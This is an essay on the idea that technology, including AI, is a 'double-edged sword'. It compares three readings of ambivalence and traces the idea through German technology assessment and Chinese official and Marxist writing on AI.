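# The ambivalence of technology and AI as a "double-edged sword"

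## What it means to call a technology ambivalent

The ambivalence thesis is the claim that every technology brings both benefit and harm. German writers discuss it as *Ambivalenz der Technik* (the ambivalence of technology), but most people know it through the image of a double-edged sword. The standard Chinese phrase is 技术是一把双刃剑, "technology is a double-edged sword", and Chinese scholars and officials now apply it to AI. The German physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker (1964) applied the same image to science in *Science and the Modern World* ("ein zweischneidiges Schwert" in the German edition of that year).

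He had in fact written the line in English ("Science, it seems, is a two-edged sword"), for a lecture series in Glasgow that the Gifford Lectures archive dates to 1959–60. In his *Preface* (1964), he explains that he preferred to write his own English rather than have a German text translated. By "science" he meant science and technology together, which he compared to two trees whose trunks have grown into one. His examples matter more than the image. Medicine and hygiene had saved enormous numbers of lives, and the world's population had more than doubled within a century, with no obvious way of feeding everyone. Atomic weapons, made to kill, seemed to be helping to keep the peace. People who owned many time-saving machines never had any time. Hardly anyone in these examples is abusing anything. The doctors, for instance, successfully did the good they intended, and the difficulty of feeding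 everyone grew out of that success.

Many people who call a technology a double-edged sword mean that either a good or a bad person might use it. This is different from saying that the technology itself is ambivalent, and the difference has practical consequences for technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of a technology early to advise politics and the public. The sociologist Renate Mayntz (2014), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, traces TA to two insights: technology does not develop by a fixed inner logic, and its results are not always beneficial. Under the definition that the Association of German Engineers adopted in 1991, assessors analyse the state of a technology and how it could develop, estimate its direct and indirect consequences and those of the alternatives, judge them against stated goals and values, and work out the options for action. The German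 parliament has had an office for this since 1990. Its advice will differ a good deal depending on whether the harm comes from the users or from the technology itself.

### Three readings, tried on a knife, a car and an enrichment plant

Calling a technology ambivalent can mean at least three things. On the use reading, a technology can do good or harm, and its users decide which. On the side-effect reading, even well-meant use brings unintended harm along with the intended benefit. On the inseparability reading, benefit and harm come from the same features of the technology, so nobody can have one without the other.

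The usual example for the use reading is a knife, which can peel an apple or kill a neighbour. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1990) repeats this comparison in *The Technological Bluff* in order to call it absurd, but it seems fine as a description of knives. Knives also cause unintended harm, though mostly just cut fingers. Inseparability is harder to judge. An edge that can cut an apple can also cut skin, so the *capacity* for harm is inseparable from the benefit, but the harm itself is not, since most kitchen knives never cause anything worse than a nicked thumb.

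The side-effect reading fits the car best. The use reading covers a driver who steers into a crowd on purpose, but such misuse explains very few of the harms that *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2018) lists: traffic victims, emissions that damage health and the environment, oil extraction, and a contribution to climate change. People driving to work with no bad intent are enough to produce all of them. Whether the harm is also inseparable from the technology depends on the harm. Exhaust comes from the combustion engine, and an electric motor moves the same car without any, though the power station and the mine may cause harms of their own. The danger to pedestrians is harder to separate, because it comes from moving a heavy object quickly, which is the car's purpose. Seat belts, barriers and speed limits reduce the harm from weight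 and speed, but no designer has removed it.

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent of it and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but the same kind of equipment can produce either. Liebert and Schmidt give enrichment as a leading case of intrinsic two-sidedness in a technology. Inspectors can monitor a plant's output, but engineers cannot build a centrifuge that works only for peaceful purposes. The use reading also fits, because a government decides how far to enrich. The side-effect reading fits least well, because a plant that makes only reactor fuel may do little damage by running, although it will worry neighbouring countries from the start.

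An enrichment plant, dangerous as it is, is more like a knife than a car. The capacity for harm is inherent in both the plant and the knife, but the worst outcome depends on someone's decision, so it makes sense to ask who controls them. That question is of little use for cars, because a car produces the same exhaust however good the driver's intentions are.

### Neutrality, and why only some readings contradict it

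The neutrality thesis is the claim that a technology has no value of its own and that only its use is good or bad. The claim is common in conversation, but Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds few explicit defences of it by philosophers. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

The use reading is close to the claim that technology is neutral, but differs slightly from it. A person can hold that users decide while also thinking that a handgun makes some decisions much easier than others. Neutrality requires the further claim that the object does not incline users either way. Ellul equates the two views, holding that whoever believes that everything depends on the use believes that technique is neutral. People who say "it depends how you use it" do usually seem to mean both.

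If the inseparability reading concerns outcomes and not just capacities, it contradicts neutrality. When a technology does harm in its normal working, whoever operates it and for whatever purpose, the fault cannot lie only in the use. A defender of neutrality can reply that an engine's carbon dioxide emissions are a physical fact, and are bad only because people mind a warmer climate. Gerhard Banse and Ernst-Otto Reher (2011), in *Ambivalenzen von Technologien*, accept part of this. They hold that chances and dangers are relative to a purpose and to values that people already have. Their example is hopes and fears about the internet and democracy, which nobody can sort into chances and dangers without first judging what is good. But if physical effects have no value until somebody supplies it, neither do uses, since a stabbing is also a physical event. The reply is therefore about where values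 come from, and does not help determine whether better users would solve the problem.

Ellul also argues that people cannot choose freely how to use a technology, because living with it changes them and adapts them to it. Any given use is therefore partly their choice and partly the result of pressure from the technical environment. His best-known illustration is gunpowder, which he says the Chinese used only for fireworks until its other potential could no longer be neglected. The history is wrong, since Chinese armies had gunpowder weapons by the eleventh century. Ellul is also inconsistent about whether ambivalence is built into technology. He writes that it is "not intrinsic" and shows itself only in the effects, but a page later he writes that good and bad effects lie "intrinsically" in all technique. On a charitable reading, he means that the causes are built in but one has to look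 at the results to find them.

If he were right that every harmful potential gets exploited sooner or later, the enrichment example would no longer be reassuring, and TA would have little to do. Mayntz counts the early Ellul among the writers who saw technology as an autonomous force, a view she thinks nobody now shares, and she insists that choices about use determine the consequences. Her position leans towards the use reading but does not quite commit her to it, since assessors can also choose between technologies, such as coal and nuclear power, and that choice makes sense even where each option has a harm that nobody can remove.

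### Kranzberg's law, dual use and mixed feelings

In *Technology and History*, the American historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986) set out six "laws" of technology, which he called truisms. The first reads: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." People often quote it as if it were the ambivalence thesis. Kranzberg explained that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances.

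Kranzberg's main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it once they understood what it did to food chains, and they could afford a slightly more expensive substitute. India kept using it. Citing the World Health Organization, Kranzberg reports that DDT cut malaria there from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. The same chemical had a different balance of benefits and harms in each place because the disease burden and the price of the alternatives differed. This is a claim about context, and Kranzberg's law does not commit him to the ambivalence thesis, which is a claim about every technology.

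The words "nor is it neutral" in Kranzberg's law are open to different interpretations. Eric Schatzberg, writing in Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, finds that Kranzberg's own explanation barely goes beyond unintended consequences, which sociologists had been discussing since the 1930s. He prefers a stronger interpretation, in which technology is a form of human action and therefore carries human values, good and evil. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) quotes the law, calls it a category error to describe AI as good or bad, and locates the non-neutrality in how people choose, or are coerced, to use and develop AI. That may well be true, but it partly returns to the view that technology itself is neutral, which the law denies. Kranzberg's address presenting the law also named Ellul as a source of an intellectual cliché. Ellul describes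 technical development in nearly the same words as Kranzberg, as neither good, bad nor neutral, and means that no one can separate the good from the bad.

Dual use is a narrower concept than any of these. It means that one technology can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Mayntz remarks that drones can carry both parcels and bombs. This potential makes drones dual-use even if no drone ever drops a bomb. The exhaust of a family car, by contrast, is a typical example of a harmful side effect and does not involve dual use.

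Writers on ambivalence disagree about whether the term covers deliberate misuse. Banse and Reher include it, listing chances, dangers and misuse together, but their summary of a paper by Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski in the same volume clearly distinguishes ambivalent effects from conscious misuse. Their definition of misuse as use against a thing's purpose also conflicts with their decision to count weapons as misuse, since a bomb that explodes over its target does exactly what its makers intended.

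In everyday use, "ambivalent" describes a person with mixed feelings, rather than a technology with mixed effects. The Latin roots, *ambo* (both) and *valere* (to be worth), suit either sense, but either can apply without the other. Car buyers in 1955, for example, did not on the whole have mixed feelings about cars. Ellul also distinguishes ambivalence, which he uses for two definite and opposite tendencies, from "ambiguity", which he uses for what is confused or indeterminate. Weizsäcker did use "ambiguity" in his lecture, partly because he was describing the limits of his knowledge. Each effect might give way to a greater one, and he could not tell whether that would be better or worse.

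### Does it hold of every technology?

Banse and Reher claim without reservation that every advance produces ambivalences. They report one exception from their symposium, Norbert Mertzsch's remark that only saving on energy services is free of them. This is hardly a counterexample, because it consists in doing without. Mayntz writes, more carefully, that people have also attributed negative consequences to almost every innovation. Her claim is easier to defend, but it is partly about people, who have at times blamed new machines for harm they did not cause.

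A smoke detector costs a little money, needs a battery, and goes off when someone burns the toast. If these count as harms, the thesis that every technology is ambivalent holds for smoke detectors, but it also holds for umbrellas and going for a walk, which makes it too trivial to justify official study. If only serious harm counts, the smoke detector looks like a counterexample.

Vaccines are a harder case because they can cause severe reactions, which are rare but extremely serious for the few people affected. Many vaccines therefore do seriously harm someone, but no well-tested vaccine against a dangerous disease does enough harm to put its use in doubt. Whether the thesis holds depends on how much harm a technology must do to count as ambivalent, and its defenders seldom specify this.

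Ellul at least saw that calling technology ambivalent could be trivial. He argues that all technical progress involves some loss, and he sets aside effort and invested capital as obvious. The losses he counts are others, such as the nervous exhaustion of shift workers and the trade that Tuareg caravans lost to trucks. These losses are real, but he picked the examples, and no number of them can show that all progress involves loss. His next proposition, that progress at each stage raises more and greater problems than it solves, is much stronger than the claim that technology is ambivalent. Smoke detectors seem to be a counterexample, since it is difficult to think of a greater problem they have raised than the one they address.

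The best reply is that we learn little from testing one detector in one hallway, because harm may appear only at scale or in combination. Liebert and Schmidt point out that a single car would be unproblematic, and that the trouble came with hundreds of millions of them. Kranzberg likewise traces many problems to apparently benign technologies that people used on a massive scale. He also gives an example of harm from combination, which nobody would have found by inspecting a tall chimney on its own. Industry built smokestacks hundreds of feet high to keep soot off nearby towns, but the sulphur dioxide they released at that height combined with water vapour and fell as acid rain on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

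This reply is persuasive for DDT and the car, which would both have passed an early inspection. It is less persuasive for the vaccine, where Weizsäcker and Ellul both point to population growth as the hidden harm of medicine. The world's population has grown from about three billion in 1960 to more than eight billion without the general famine they feared. It is also somewhat odd to count the survivors as a harm, since their survival was the benefit.

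The larger difficulty is the word "may". If a harm that nobody has yet seen, at a scale nobody has yet reached, is enough to defend the thesis, then no smoke detector could count against it. The thesis then becomes advice to keep looking for harms, since a clean record on a small scale proves little, rather than a finding about all technologies. That advice is sound, but it applies equally to the smoke detector and the enrichment plant, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them to worry about.

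## Ambivalence in German technology assessment

In 1977 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker defined ambivalence as the experience people have when they achieve a goal and then find that it was not really what they wanted, or even that it prevented what they wanted. Liebert and Schmidt take up this definition in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* and argue that technology assessment needs a theory of ambivalence.

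The definition describes a worse outcome than the ambivalence thesis does. An ordinary side effect leaves the goal intact, since a car gets its driver to work even though its exhaust pollutes the air. Weizsäcker meant cases where the goal itself is not achieved. For example, governments promoted biofuels from food crops to slow climate change, but where farmers cleared forest to grow the crops, the clearing could release more carbon than the fuel would save in decades.

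The definition is awkward for people who want to give advice early, because nobody can have the experience before reaching the goal. Still, Weizsäcker wrote in 1964 that recognizing the ambivalence is the first step out of it, and that anyone who misses it is hopelessly at its mercy.

### Jonas on the danger of success

The philosopher Hans Jonas explained why this experience is so common in the modern world. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that recent technology had changed the basis of ethics, and he developed his reasons in two German books published in 1979 and 1985. According to Šimek's overview of this work, *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase*, Jonas found five properties in modern technical practice. The first is the ambivalence of its effects. The others are the pressure to use whatever people can make, a reach that extends across the globe and far into the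 future, the breakdown of an ethics centred on human beings, and the metaphysical questions that these developments raise.

Jonas contrasts modern technology with older technology, which he describes as a stock of tools and skills. Older technology served ends that hardly changed, and the great early civilisations soon had what they needed and went on using it. Modern technology, which he dates from the machines of the late eighteenth century, is a process that never settles in this way. It meets the old ends more easily, but it also creates ends that nobody had thought of, and these soon become necessities that require more technology. Jonas thinks this process rests on the premise that there is always something new and better to find. If he is right, the danger lies in success, because a technology that works well will spread and its harms will spread with it, even if everyone means well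 and nothing breaks. Liebert and Schmidt illustrate this with the car, which is a problem only because there are so many of them.

This explains much environmental damage that neither malice nor malfunction can account for. It is weaker as a general law, because the explosion at Chernobyl was a failure. Success also creates demand for remedies, and the catalytic converter would probably not have been developed if there had been only a few thousand cars.

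If Jonas is right about the car, an assessor has to ask how many cars there will be as well as how good each one is. TA seldom does this. Sand (2021), in *RRI und Postwachstumsökonomie als Herausforderungen für die Technikfolgenabschätzung*, quotes Armin Grunwald, the best-known theorist of German TA, who complains that the field usually takes economic growth as given and thereby "castrates itself".

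### Consequences or core

Grunwald heads both Germany's largest technology assessment (TA) institute, in Karlsruhe, and the parliament's TA office, so his view of ambivalence carries weight. In *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung*, Grunwald (2012) finds it above all in unintended side effects, such as accidents, pollution, openings for misuse, and society's growing dependence on large technical systems. Perhaps his most useful observation is that benefits and harms are unfairly distributed. When a town council chooses a site for a landfill, it solves the town's waste problem, but the people next door get the smell and the falling house prices. The council regards these as side effects, but they are the main effect for the neighbours. On this account, a technology can be ambivalent even if no single person gets both the benefit and the harm.

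Liebert and Schmidt object that calling the consequences of technology ambivalent leaves it unclear how deep the ambivalence goes. They think it is already present in the scientific and technical core, before anyone has used the product, and that unwanted consequences largely originate there. Grunwald holds the more usual view that the ambivalence lies in the consequences, which Sand calls an essential credo of technology assessment.

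The two views lead to different work. An assessor who follows Liebert and Schmidt examines research projects and funding programmes to identify what in the emerging technology could cause harm, whether that harm is inevitable or depends on certain conditions, whether another design would avoid at least part of it, and how well the technology tolerates mistakes. This has to happen while the research is still under way. Liebert and Schmidt argue that the gap between basic research and finished technology is disappearing, so built-in problems take effect faster and later corrections hardly ever succeed.

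In *Technikfolgenabschätzung als Schritt zu transformativer Wissenschaft* (Grunwald, 2013), Grunwald also rejects "wait and see" and asks assessors to look early for opportunities as well as dangers. But he doesn't expect an early look to settle much, because people use things in ways that no designer foresaw, and so a good design cannot determine what happens later (*Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*, an interview; Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). Assessors therefore keep working as the technology matures, and their tasks change. At first they mostly clarify concepts and what is at stake. They develop scenarios once fields of application become visible, and later turn to concrete designs, rules, and monitoring of the products in use. At each stage they offer alternatives and leave the decision to others. The parliament's office, for example, gives members a set of options, where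 a scientific academy would often give them a recommendation.

Grunwald mentions that many people once welcomed asbestos, to show that new things are not necessarily good, but the example better supports his opponents' view. Asbestos insulates well because its fibres are fine and almost indestructible, and for much the same reasons they lodge in the lungs and cause cancer. The danger did not depend on any unexpected use, and research on the fibre could have revealed it. The car's effect on the climate is a mixed case. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by several degrees, but he expected such a rise to take a very long time because he did not foresee how much fuel people would burn. An assessor who studied only the engine would not have foreseen this either.

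The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. In the 2026 interview Grunwald himself speaks of a "deep and inherent ambivalence" in technological progress, but all his examples, from climate change to microplastics, are consequences. Liebert and Schmidt study the core because of the consequences it will have. The two sides still disagree about how much anyone can know in advance. That varies from case to case, since the effect of a fibre on a lung is much easier to predict than the ways people will use a telephone.

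### Five types of ambivalence

To make the search more systematic, Liebert and Schmidt distinguish five types of ambivalence. One is a conflict between wanted effects and unwanted consequences, as when nuclear power supplies electricity but also creates risks inherent in the technology. Another is dual use, as with satellites that can survey the earth and help an army plan a war. The ambivalence of success comes from Jonas, and Liebert and Schmidt give fossil fuels as an example besides the car. They add that some kinds of solar power may run into a similar problem, because expanding them worldwide would depend on limited raw materials.

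The ambivalence of promises concerns claims that researchers make to win support. Liebert and Schmidt's example is the "clean" fusion reactor, and assessors should ask whether the science supports the promise. Finally, people may disagree about whether the intended effect is desirable. Gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would, can be controversial even if they work as planned. In such cases, Liebert and Schmidt want assessors to ask whether a less technical or non-technical method would reach the same goal.

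The list is useful, but it doesn't fit their thesis very well. Exaggerated promises come from grant applications rather than from the technology, and a fusion reactor that never works does no harm beyond the wasted money and time. The dispute over gene drives is mostly about values, since two people can agree on what a gene drive would do to a mosquito population and still disagree on whether anyone should use it. Success depends on how widely a technology is used, which for cars depends on prices, roads and incomes as well as on engines. The technical core clearly matters only for dual use and for the conflict between effects and consequences, and even there an assessor has to find out whether a different design would help.

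Liebert and Schmidt hope that TA will eventually predict the type of ambivalence from the type of technology. They sketch three overlapping groups: technologies that could cause catastrophe or lasting damage, technologies that intervene deeply in natural processes, and technologies that transform society. They call this a distant goal, which seems right. For instance, they use big data as an example of both a transformative technology and dual use, since it can help plan public health care but also expose every patient's private life.

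### Late-modern technology

Their most original claim concerns what they call "late-modern" technology. Engineers have traditionally looked for stable relations between cause and effect, so that a bridge or an engine behaves as they calculated. Late-modern technology instead uses self-organisation, in which the designer sets only the starting conditions and the boundaries, and the system then forms new patterns by itself. Some of the details that decide the result cannot be known, either in principle or because nobody could track them all.

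Liebert and Schmidt argue that this makes a loss of control unavoidable. A system that always returns to its old state can't form a new pattern, so anyone who wants new patterns has to push it through an unstable phase. In that phase, very small differences can have large effects, and nobody can measure or set all of them. The same instability therefore makes the system both productive and hard to predict, reproduce or correct. The gain in power can't be separated from the loss of control, which is the inseparability reading in its purest form. Jonas had described something similar in biological technology, where making a thing means releasing it into a current that carries the maker along too.

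Gene drives fit this description well, because their makers may not be able to recall an engineered organism once it breeds in the wild. Liebert and Schmidt also name robotics and autonomous software agents (programs that pursue tasks without step-by-step instructions), but they do not analyse either. The label doesn't fit all of robotics, since a welding robot that repeats one movement all day is not self-organising.

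Self-organisation also probably does not always deprive people of the control they care about. Brewers have worked with yeast for thousands of years. They set the temperature and the ingredients, and get drinkable beer almost every time without knowing what each cell is doing. Control depends on whether small differences average out, as they do in a vat, or build on each other, as they might in a wild population. Liebert and Schmidt partly allow for this when they ask whether researchers could favour resilient and inherently safe systems with only limited self-organisation. They also raise a more radical question for TA about whether society should rely on this kind of technology at all.

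### Fatalists, Ropohl and the refrigerator

Some writers would say that society no longer has that choice. According to The New Atlantis (2015), Jacques Ellul sent an essay to a conference whose organisers hoped to put modern technology under the control of reason, and participants argued over his doubt that this was still possible. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in 1963 that scientific research is two-faced by nature. He thought it naive to hope that scientists could remove the second face like a stain and then get on with their work. Günter Ropohl, a German engineer and philosopher of technology, agreed in 1996 that ambivalences grow as technology spreads and that nobody can eliminate them, but he thought people could shape them.

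Early refrigerators used coolants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn or poison people because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. Liebert and Schmidt count them among the technologies with lasting and damaging effects. The benefit and the harm both came from the molecule's stability, so no better way of using CFCs would have solved the problem.

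Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and manufacturers switched to coolants without chlorine. Many of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, as Ellul would have predicted. Many household refrigerators now use isobutane, which cools food without damaging the ozone layer and does very little harm to the climate. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

This refutes the claim that people can only exchange one harm for another of the same size. It does not refute Ropohl, because isobutane is flammable, though a refrigerator needs only a few dozen grams of it. It also shows that whether a harm is inseparable from a technology depends on what one counts as the technology, since CFCs could not be used without the harm but refrigerators could run without CFCs.

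Nuclear technology supports the fatalists better, because nobody has yet found a solution for it comparable to isobutane. Liebert and Schmidt think that attempts to reduce its ambivalences only produce new ones, and some history supports this. Certain reactors run on natural uranium and so need no enrichment plant, but their spent fuel contains plutonium. India used plutonium from such a reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974.

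Societies can also reduce harm without redesigning anything. In Banse and Reher's Leibniz-Sozietät volume, Wolfgang Fratzscher traces Germany's technical inspection associations to the dangers of early heat engineering. Banse and Reher expect science, money and social policy to improve the balance of opportunities and dangers, but think only legislators and inspectors can prevent misuse.

### Applying the idea to AI

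In the 2026 interview, Grunwald applies the side-effect reading to AI. He argues that developers may build an AI system for entirely justifiable purposes, but its spread and use can still have ethically or legally unwelcome consequences. His evidence is the German Ethics Council's 2023 study of AI, which identifies possible unintended consequences in several fields. The Council looked at medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and asked whether handing tasks to machines expands or reduces people's own scope for action. For example, a doctor who relies on good diagnostic software may gradually lose the skill needed to check it, even though nobody has misused the software.

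The parliament's TA office had a different difficulty when it studied care robots. According to Grunwald, the study raised the question of what society understands by good care, which measuring efficiency could not answer. In Liebert and Schmidt's terms, this question is about whether the effect itself is desirable. Until people agree on what good care is, they can't say whether a robot that washes a patient quickly and safely is a benefit with side effects or the wrong thing to build.

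Grunwald moves closer to the use reading when his interviewer asks about a world dominated by AI. He answers that AI calculates and has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anything. In his view, people hand over their decisions to it, and talk of its dominance hides the companies that build it and profit from it. Elsewhere in the interview he is glad that the belief in technology's neutrality has largely disappeared, but he still puts the responsibility firmly on people.

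He is right that companies benefit when the public treats their decisions as fate. But his argument does not answer the worry about late-modern technology, which does not depend on the technology having a will. A gene drive has no intentions either, and it could still spread beyond anyone's control. The relevant question is how well developers can predict and correct what an AI system does.

The idea of late-modern technology fits AI better in some ways than in others. Developers of large AI models choose the data, the network structure and the training goal, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that produce the behaviour, and nobody can work out all of that behaviour from the numbers. In this respect, the developers closely resemble a designer who sets only starting conditions and boundaries. The part about instability fits less well. The overall performance of such models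 improves fairly predictably with more data and computing power, as with the brewer's yeast, though particular abilities and faults are much harder to foresee. Those faults are more serious in an autonomous agent, which can act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

Grunwald and Frigo also discuss whether AI could do TA itself. Grunwald thinks it can only simulate TA. One of his reasons is that AI learns from past data and so can only extend old patterns. This reason is weak, because human assessors have no data from the future either, as he says earlier in the interview, and AI models have produced new results despite learning from old material. His point about participation is better, because TA is supposed to include the people a technology will affect, and a model's guess at what residents near a landfill would say is no substitute for asking them. He does welcome AI as a tool for handling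 evidence and simulating possible futures.

Grunwald's greatest concern is that technology assessment could always come too late to change anything. Careful assessment takes time, and digital technology and global competition keep shortening the time between an idea and a product. If this continues, he warns, technology could end up determining its own course. He stresses that this is not a prediction. Still, it is a notable concession from someone who has spent his career arguing against technological fatalism, because it implies that whether the fatalists are wrong depends on how fast technology moves.

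## The double-edged sword in Chinese writing on AI

Chinese leaders usually mention the double-edged sword to introduce a policy, and say little about what the image means. The policy is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security", which means that officials should plan growth and risk control together. The word 安全 covers both safety and security, so the policy applies to faulty diagnosis programs as well as foreign hackers. The sentence after the metaphor usually shows which danger the speaker has in mind.

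### From the internet to AI

An early form of the formula concerned the internet. In February 2014, Xi Jinping compared cybersecurity and "informatization", the spread of information technology, to two wings of one body and two wheels of one vehicle. Officials had to plan and carry out both together, according to a collection of his remarks from the series 学习路上 (2015).

In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* of 19 April 2016, Xi (2016) said that "many technologies" throughout history have been double-edged swords. They can enrich society, he said, but "some people" can also use them to harm the public. The comparison comes in a passage on handling security and development correctly. In the sentence after it, he turned to the growing threats to computer networks, and then to China's weak defences against attacks by other states.

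This is the use reading of the image, since the harm Xi described comes from people who intend it. The second edge adds nothing here, because a criminal could do the same damage with a single-edged sword. Xi also said "many" technologies, so he was not committing himself to the ambivalence thesis, which is about all of them.

Xi did not conclude that China should avoid risky technology. Earlier in the speech he promised not to reject any new technology that raises productivity or improves people's lives, and later he warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost.

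Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, called AI a double-edged sword on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on the subject. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he said that whether AI is good or evil depends on how humankind uses it, regulates it and "balances scientific development and security". The English text in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), part of a database of AI policy documents, has just "development and security", which is closer to the usual formula. He then called for multilateralism, dialogue and common guiding principles, and later accused some developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology.

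Zhang's version is broader than Xi's because it makes governments responsible as well as users, but it still fits his own examples rather badly. Just before mentioning the sword, he listed concerns about privacy, false information, inequality and lost jobs, and singled out terrorists as a particular danger. Terrorists fit well with the idea that harm depends on how people use AI. But an employer who buys software to save money is not misusing it, and people may still lose their jobs.

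The image is also used outside China. At the same meeting, Switzerland's representative called AI a double-edged sword because it makes disinformation worse but can also detect it. The policy formula in Zhang's sentence is more distinctively Chinese, and Xi had repeated it a few days earlier. Xinhua's *习近平对网络安全和信息化工作作出重要指示*, a report of his instructions on internet policy, lists the formula fourth among ten principles.

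The formula does not specify which goal takes priority when the two conflict. Zhang called safety the "bottom line", but ended by promising that China would "continue to prioritize development". Both supporters and opponents of delaying a risky AI system could quote him in support of their position.

### Did the warning get stronger in 2026?

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports Xi as saying that AI brings an unprecedented opportunity for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", though it does not use the "double-edged sword" metaphor. Xi then called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

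The metaphor appeared again on 8 July 2026, in a speech by Xi to the country's leading scientists and engineers, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full. In the last of six points, Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect (效应) was "becoming increasingly apparent", as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Immediately afterwards, he told officials to coordinate development and security, follow new technologies closely, and keep them safe and controllable.

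Two days later the consultancy Trivium China called this a "rhetorical escalation". According to its *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Xi's tone has moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

The grammar gives this view some support. In 2016 Xi said what some people *could* do with a technology, and in 2023 Zhang said that the outcome depended on humankind. In 2026 Xi described something that was already happening, without mentioning any users. An "effect" can be unintended, so the 2026 wording allows the side-effect reading but does not require it.

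The earlier texts make the change look smaller. Xi already said in 2016 that cyber threats were becoming more prominent every day, and Zhang described growing concern about AI in the present tense. The Politburo summary says AI brings risks, without the qualifier "might". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that countries must weigh AI development against the security risks and that they urgently needed a consensus, as reported in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

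"Is going wrong" also describes only the harms. If a double-edged effect is becoming more apparent, so are the benefits, and the speech gives no example of harm that AI has done. Most of it is about speeding up research, and its first point puts AI first among the frontier fields in which China should launch major projects. The remedies have hardly changed either. In the 2026 speech they are again monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost exactly as in the Politburo summary.

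Better evidence for Trivium's view than the sword metaphor came a week after that view was published. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not mention the sword. Zhang had already spoken of risks beyond human control in 2023, but a warning from Xi carries more weight in China than one from an ambassador. There does seem to have been a modest escalation.

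### Commentators and Marxists

Without a count, it is hard to say how common the phrase is in Chinese writing on AI, so the following cases are only examples. One is a 2024 commentary whose title asks how we should respond to the AI "double-edged sword". According to a summary in *How to Wield AI*, published by ICS, an Indian institute that translates Chinese texts, the commentary begins with that year's Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, which both recognised work connected with AI. It mentions the laureate Geoffrey Hinton's call for scientists and society to ensure responsible use, and concludes that China must encourage innovation while keeping AI controllable and ethical. Official texts also move from AI's benefits and risks to a goal for each.

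The English title translates 应对 as "wield", but the Chinese verb means to respond to or cope with something, and people can cope with a danger they did not create. "Wield" implies that the reader holds the sword, which makes it seem obvious that the metaphor is about use.

Xu Li, chairman of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, comes closer to the neutrality thesis. Xinhua (2026) quotes him as saying that technology is not good or bad by nature, and that what matters is the values and rules with which people design and use it. But including design weakens the claim that technology is neutral. If developers build an app to keep people dependent on it, which Xu says good AI should not do, the app has a harmful purpose before anyone uses it.

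Chinese Marxists have an older word, contradiction, for things that bring both benefit and harm. Marx said in 1856 that everything in his day seemed pregnant with its contrary. His example was machinery, which could shorten people's work but was starving and overworking them. Xi and Zhang do not cite Marx when they mention the sword. Xi did appeal to dialectics in his 2016 speech, but about whether China should develop all its technology alone or build on foreign technology. He thought that both sides were too absolute and were not thinking dialectically.

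Scholars draw the connection to Marx more directly. In *从机器悖论到智能悖论* ("From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox"), Xiao Feng (2021), a professor of Marxism, argues that AI has extended the "machine paradox" of industrial capitalism, in which machines deepened the alienation of labour. In Xiao's account, capital once used machines to appropriate the forces of nature and now uses AI to appropriate data and scientific power as well, which makes exploitation more widespread and harder to see.

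Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradoxes of Its Development"), matches each benefit of AI with a harm that he blames on capitalism. AI raises productivity and could give people more free time, but workers who do not own the machines become unemployed. It creates wealth, but wages stay within narrow limits and inequality grows. It strengthens people's control over their lives, but competition for profit leaves them enslaved to things. Liu proposes replacing private ownership with public ownership.

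Yuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* argues that the benefits and risks of AI both come from its application, which ultimately depends on a society's mode of production. On this account, the harm is separable from the technology. This is a version of the use reading in which the user is a whole economic system. It explains unemployment better than Xi's reference to "some people" does, because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. A factory owner who keeps all the workers while competitors automate may go bankrupt.

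The metaphor also permits a good deal of optimism. Wang (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence"), blames alienation on the capitalist use of AI and thinks AI's positive effects deserve more attention than its negative ones. He expects AI to end wage labour under capitalism and considers fears that it will end humanity contrary to the facts.

But China has many private technology companies, and in the 2016 speech Xi defended an economy that mixes public and private ownership. He also told search engines not to rank results only by how much someone had paid. If the pursuit of profit causes the harm, at least some of it should occur in China too. Other harms do not depend on who owns the system. A language model that generates a fake court ruling will mislead a lawyer in a state office as easily as a lawyer in a private firm.

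### Scholars who reject the tool
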